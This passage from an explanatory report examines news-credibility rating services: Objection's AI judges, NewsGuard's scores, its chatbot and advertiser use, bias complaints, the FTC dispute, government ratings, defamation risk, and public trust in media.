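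Other cases would have been hard to settle with a simple verdict. Ward-Brennan found ten live cases on the site, including a judgment against CNN over a story that the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted a horse dewormer, ivermectin, during the pandemic. Doctors also prescribe ivermectin to people, so CNN's description could be accurate about the drug and still mislead viewers about what Rogan took. Another case concerned Senator Bernie Sanders's statement that Benjamin Netanyahu is a war criminal. That statement is partly a legal and moral judgment.

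D'Souza defended AI judges by citing a University of Chicago study in which a language model relied on precedent 99% of the time and human judges did so 61% of the time. The researchers rejected the conclusion that the model was the better judge. Consistency also matters less when the main task is to find out what happened, because a model can apply the same bad rule to every anonymous source and still be consistent.

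Objection took the site down in late May 2026, shortly after D'Souza's interview with The Intercept. He said that customers had asked for more complex investigations and would pay much more for them, so the team was retooling the website. When The Intercept published its article, the site showed only a notice that the company was rebuilding "for an epistemic and primary sourced future". Here & Now's *Objection* (2026) reports that Gary Baum, a journalist at The Hollywood Reporter, had been baffled by an email from the company telling him that someone had filed an objection to his work.

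### How NewsGuard's scores reach advertisers and chatbots

NewsGuard sells its ratings to readers, but advertisers can act on them at a much larger scale. Software places most online advertising, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Few companies know where all their ads appear. NewsGuard reported that the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on the Kremlin-controlled site Sputnik News in 2019. To avoid this, an ad agency can set its software to skip low-scoring sites.

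A rule against buying ads on low-scoring sites can have a much bigger effect than a warning icon, which did little to change what the average reader visited in the experiment by Aslett and colleagues. It also makes small differences in scores matter. Suppose an agency buys no ads on sites that score below 60, and an outlet scores exactly 60. If the outlet stops naming its writers and drops to 55, it loses all of the agency's business. The outlet then has a strong incentive to restore the bylines, which is much easier than improving its reporting.

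NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. This supports Forethought's view that ratings can change behaviour. But the figure covers transparency as well as credibility, so it doesn't show how many sites became more accurate.

The company has also licensed its data to AI developers since 2023, and on June 23, 2026 it launched a chatbot, NewsGuard AI. The chatbot answers questions using about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard's analysts have rated as generally reliable. *How Can You Trust the News?* (Battelle, 2026) reports that it is free up to a limit and then costs $6 a month, and that the publishers it cites receive a share of the revenue. Battelle, who owns shares in NewsGuard, found it "super useful". *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that by September it was also available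 in France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the UK.

The chatbot uses curated retrieval, which worked very well in DeVerna and colleagues' tests when the collection contained the answer. But NewsGuard's collection consists of outlets, so in 2002 such a chatbot would have repeated and cited Judith Miller's reports about Iraqi weapons.

The business model also creates a conflict of interest. NewsGuard now pays some of the outlets it rates, and its European marketing partners receive half of the subscription revenue from readers they bring in. NewsGuard could lose a partner by rating it harshly. There is no evidence that this has affected any score, and the published criteria make favouritism easier to spot. Outside analysts could check for bias by rating the partners again and comparing the results.

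### Complaints that NewsGuard is biased

Conservatives have long said that NewsGuard favours the left. Vazquez (2023), writing for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, found in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. NewsGuard replies to such charges by noting that it scores Fox News higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than Daily Kos.

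These examples do not contradict the average. Suppose three liberal outlets score 95, 85 and 60, and three conservative ones score 75, 65 and 25. The liberal average is 25 points higher, although two of the conservative outlets beat the lowest-scoring liberal one. Leaving out the outlet that scored 25 shrinks the gap to 10 points. The average therefore depends heavily on which outlets the analyst includes.

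Even a gap across all outlets wouldn't prove bias, because one side's outlets might be less accurate. A better test would be to remove the outlets' names from a sample of articles, have people from both parties apply NewsGuard's criteria, and compare the results with the published ratings. This would work for criteria such as false content and deceptive headlines, but not for ownership. NewsGuard also points out that two groups accused it of opposite biases within months of each other, one against conservatives and the other in their favor. This shows only that its critics disagree, since a biased rater can also have critics on both sides.

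In a newer complaint, *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that NewsGuard scores China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as high as the conservative network Newsmax. The scoring system can produce this result without any political bias. For example, a state newspaper that failed the criteria on false content, responsible reporting and the separation of news from opinion would still score 47.5 if it corrected errors, avoided deceptive headlines, labelled its advertising and disclosed its owners, managers and writers. A private site that failed the same three criteria, and also those on corrections, headlines and advertising, would score 17.5.

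Neither outlet in this example would count as credible on NewsGuard's scale, and a score of 47.5 doesn't mean the state newspaper is almost three times as likely to tell the truth. But Sibarium's complaint does expose a weakness in the criteria, which cover whether an outlet discloses its owner but not whether the owner is a government that decides what it may print. A newspaper under that kind of control can mislead readers by leaving things out, and readers can't see that from a single score. A separate label for state control would be more informative to readers and AI developers than a few points off the total.

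### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, is about how advertisers use ratings. An advertiser that avoids a site because of its low score is making an ordinary business decision, but competing advertising agencies that agree to avoid the same sites may be running an illegal boycott, even if the scores are accurate. The FTC says it is investigating whether such agreements exist.

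In May 2025, the FTC demanded nearly all of NewsGuard's records since 2018, including customer lists and reporters' notes. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, and says its legal costs approached 30% of its revenue from the advertising service. It also says it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites. If that is right, NewsGuard could hardly have organised an effective boycott on its own, though an investigator might still want its records as evidence about advertising agencies.

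NewsGuard calls the investigation retaliation for its ratings. It cites a November 2024 post in which Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman two months later, accused it of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media. Ferguson rejected the charge in March 2026 in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients of such demands, including advertising agencies that do not rate news, and that NewsGuard had not claimed the demand led it to change anything it published. The number of recipients is a reasonable point in the FTC's favour, but Ferguson was also ruling on what his own earlier statements showed about his motives.

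NewsGuard's best evidence against the FTC is a change in the wording of a merger order. In June 2025, the FTC proposed to let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic if it stopped steering advertising according to publishers' "political or ideological viewpoints". Newsmax objected that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard. The final order, in September, instead covered services that reflect "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". An order against political boycotts wouldn't need to mention accuracy. The FTC could answer that raters can present political judgements as judgements about standards, but the new wording also restricts ratings with no political slant.

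NewsGuard describes the order as a blacklist and says one long-standing client declined to renew its contract afterwards. In April 2026, three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar terms, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. Those terms, which the FTC calls "materially identical" to Omnicom's, let an agency use such ratings if an advertiser explicitly asks for them, so the ban may be less complete than NewsGuard suggests. But agencies choose the default settings, and most advertisers probably won't ask for ratings that agencies don't offer.

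The FTC then dropped its demand for documents, saying the settlement had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard had sued in February and still wanted an injunction, because the restrictions on the agencies remained. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. She did not decide whether the FTC had violated the First Amendment, and NewsGuard may ask for an injunction again.

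Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that received a similar demand on the same day, did better in court. In August 2025, another judge blocked the demand, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". One difference is that Media Matters still faced its demand when the judge ruled, while the FTC had already withdrawn NewsGuard's.

NewsGuard appealed, and on October 6, 2026 its lawyer asked a federal appeals court to block the merger condition (MediaPost, *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition*, 2026). The judges pressed the lawyer on what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had emerged by early December.

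### When the government does the rating

The White House has issued ratings of its own. In November 2025, it added a page to its website that named media "offenders" and sorted their stories under headings such as "bias" and "malpractice". The page can't show how often an outlet is wrong, because it includes only stories the White House objects to. Specific, sourced rebuttals of individual stories can still be useful to readers.

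The White House is also the subject of many of the stories it judges. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check have their own interests, but they don't regulate anyone. Outlets that need a merger approved or a broadcasting licence renewed may treat a bad government rating as a threat, even if it carries no formal penalty.

### Is a rating an opinion or a factual claim?

A rated outlet or journalist may sue for defamation. In US law, the result depends largely on whether the rating states or implies something that a court could find false. A score of 40 out of 100 is hard to prove false because it depends on how the rater weighs different faults. "This reporter invented a quotation" is a factual claim, and adding "in our opinion" doesn't make it safe to publish. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies false facts.

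NewsGuard has already won one such case. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued it in 2023, and a federal court in New York dismissed the suit in March 2025. NewsGuard says the court held that the ratings were protected editorial opinion and compared them to a newspaper's editorial section. NewsGuard publishes its criteria and its reasons for each score, which helps because readers can see the facts behind an opinion and judge it for themselves.

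The ruling gives less protection to software that checks individual claims, since "false" is closer to a statement of fact than "40 out of 100". The word "bullshit" may be safer than a careful verdict, because courts usually treat loose insults as opinion. A written explanation carries more risk than either. If a program wrote explanations for 10,000 articles a day, about as many as The Factual graded, and one in 1,000 wrongly accused a named person of lying, it would produce ten potentially defamatory statements a day.

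Public figures who sue in the United States must also show that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. A program has no doubts in the ordinary sense, so a court would probably look at what the company knew, such as whether it left an accusation online after learning it was wrong. A quick way to appeal would therefore protect the company as well as the people it rates. English law is riskier for raters because the publisher generally has to prove that a factual allegation is substantially true.

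The law may therefore push companies towards vague scores. Forethought suggested that a reliability tracker should state that it only reports what its method produces. Such a disclaimer might help defend an overall score, but it wouldn't excuse a false accusation in the explanation. Readers need the explanation most, because a specific argument can persuade people who don't trust the rater.

### What people say they trust

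D'Souza and NewsGuard both present their products as a response to falling trust in the media. In a 2025 Gallup poll cited by The Intercept, 28% of Americans said they trusted the media. The share was 51% among Democrats and between 6% and 17% among Republicans. Battelle cites the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, in which 25% of Americans and 37% of people worldwide said they trusted the news.

People who distrust journalism may also distrust those who rate it. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. The survey is old, but the fight over NewsGuard gives little reason to think the gap has closed. Even an accurate rating will do little to settle an argument between the parties if most Republicans consider it partisan.

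People's statements about trust are also a poor guide to their behavior. In Martel and Rand's experiments, warnings worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers. Republicans also asked Grok for checks more often than Democrats did. Battelle reports that chatbots are the fastest-growing way to get news, but people who use them for news are not necessarily checking whether a story is true. Records of what people ask chatbots and what they share after reading the answers would be better evidence than another survey about trust.

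Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* wanted software that lets them retrace how it reached a verdict, points to the specific evidence it used, and makes clear where it is uncertain or information is missing. A score from 0 to 100 alone gives them almost none of this detail, which would let them find and correct a mistake without starting the check again.
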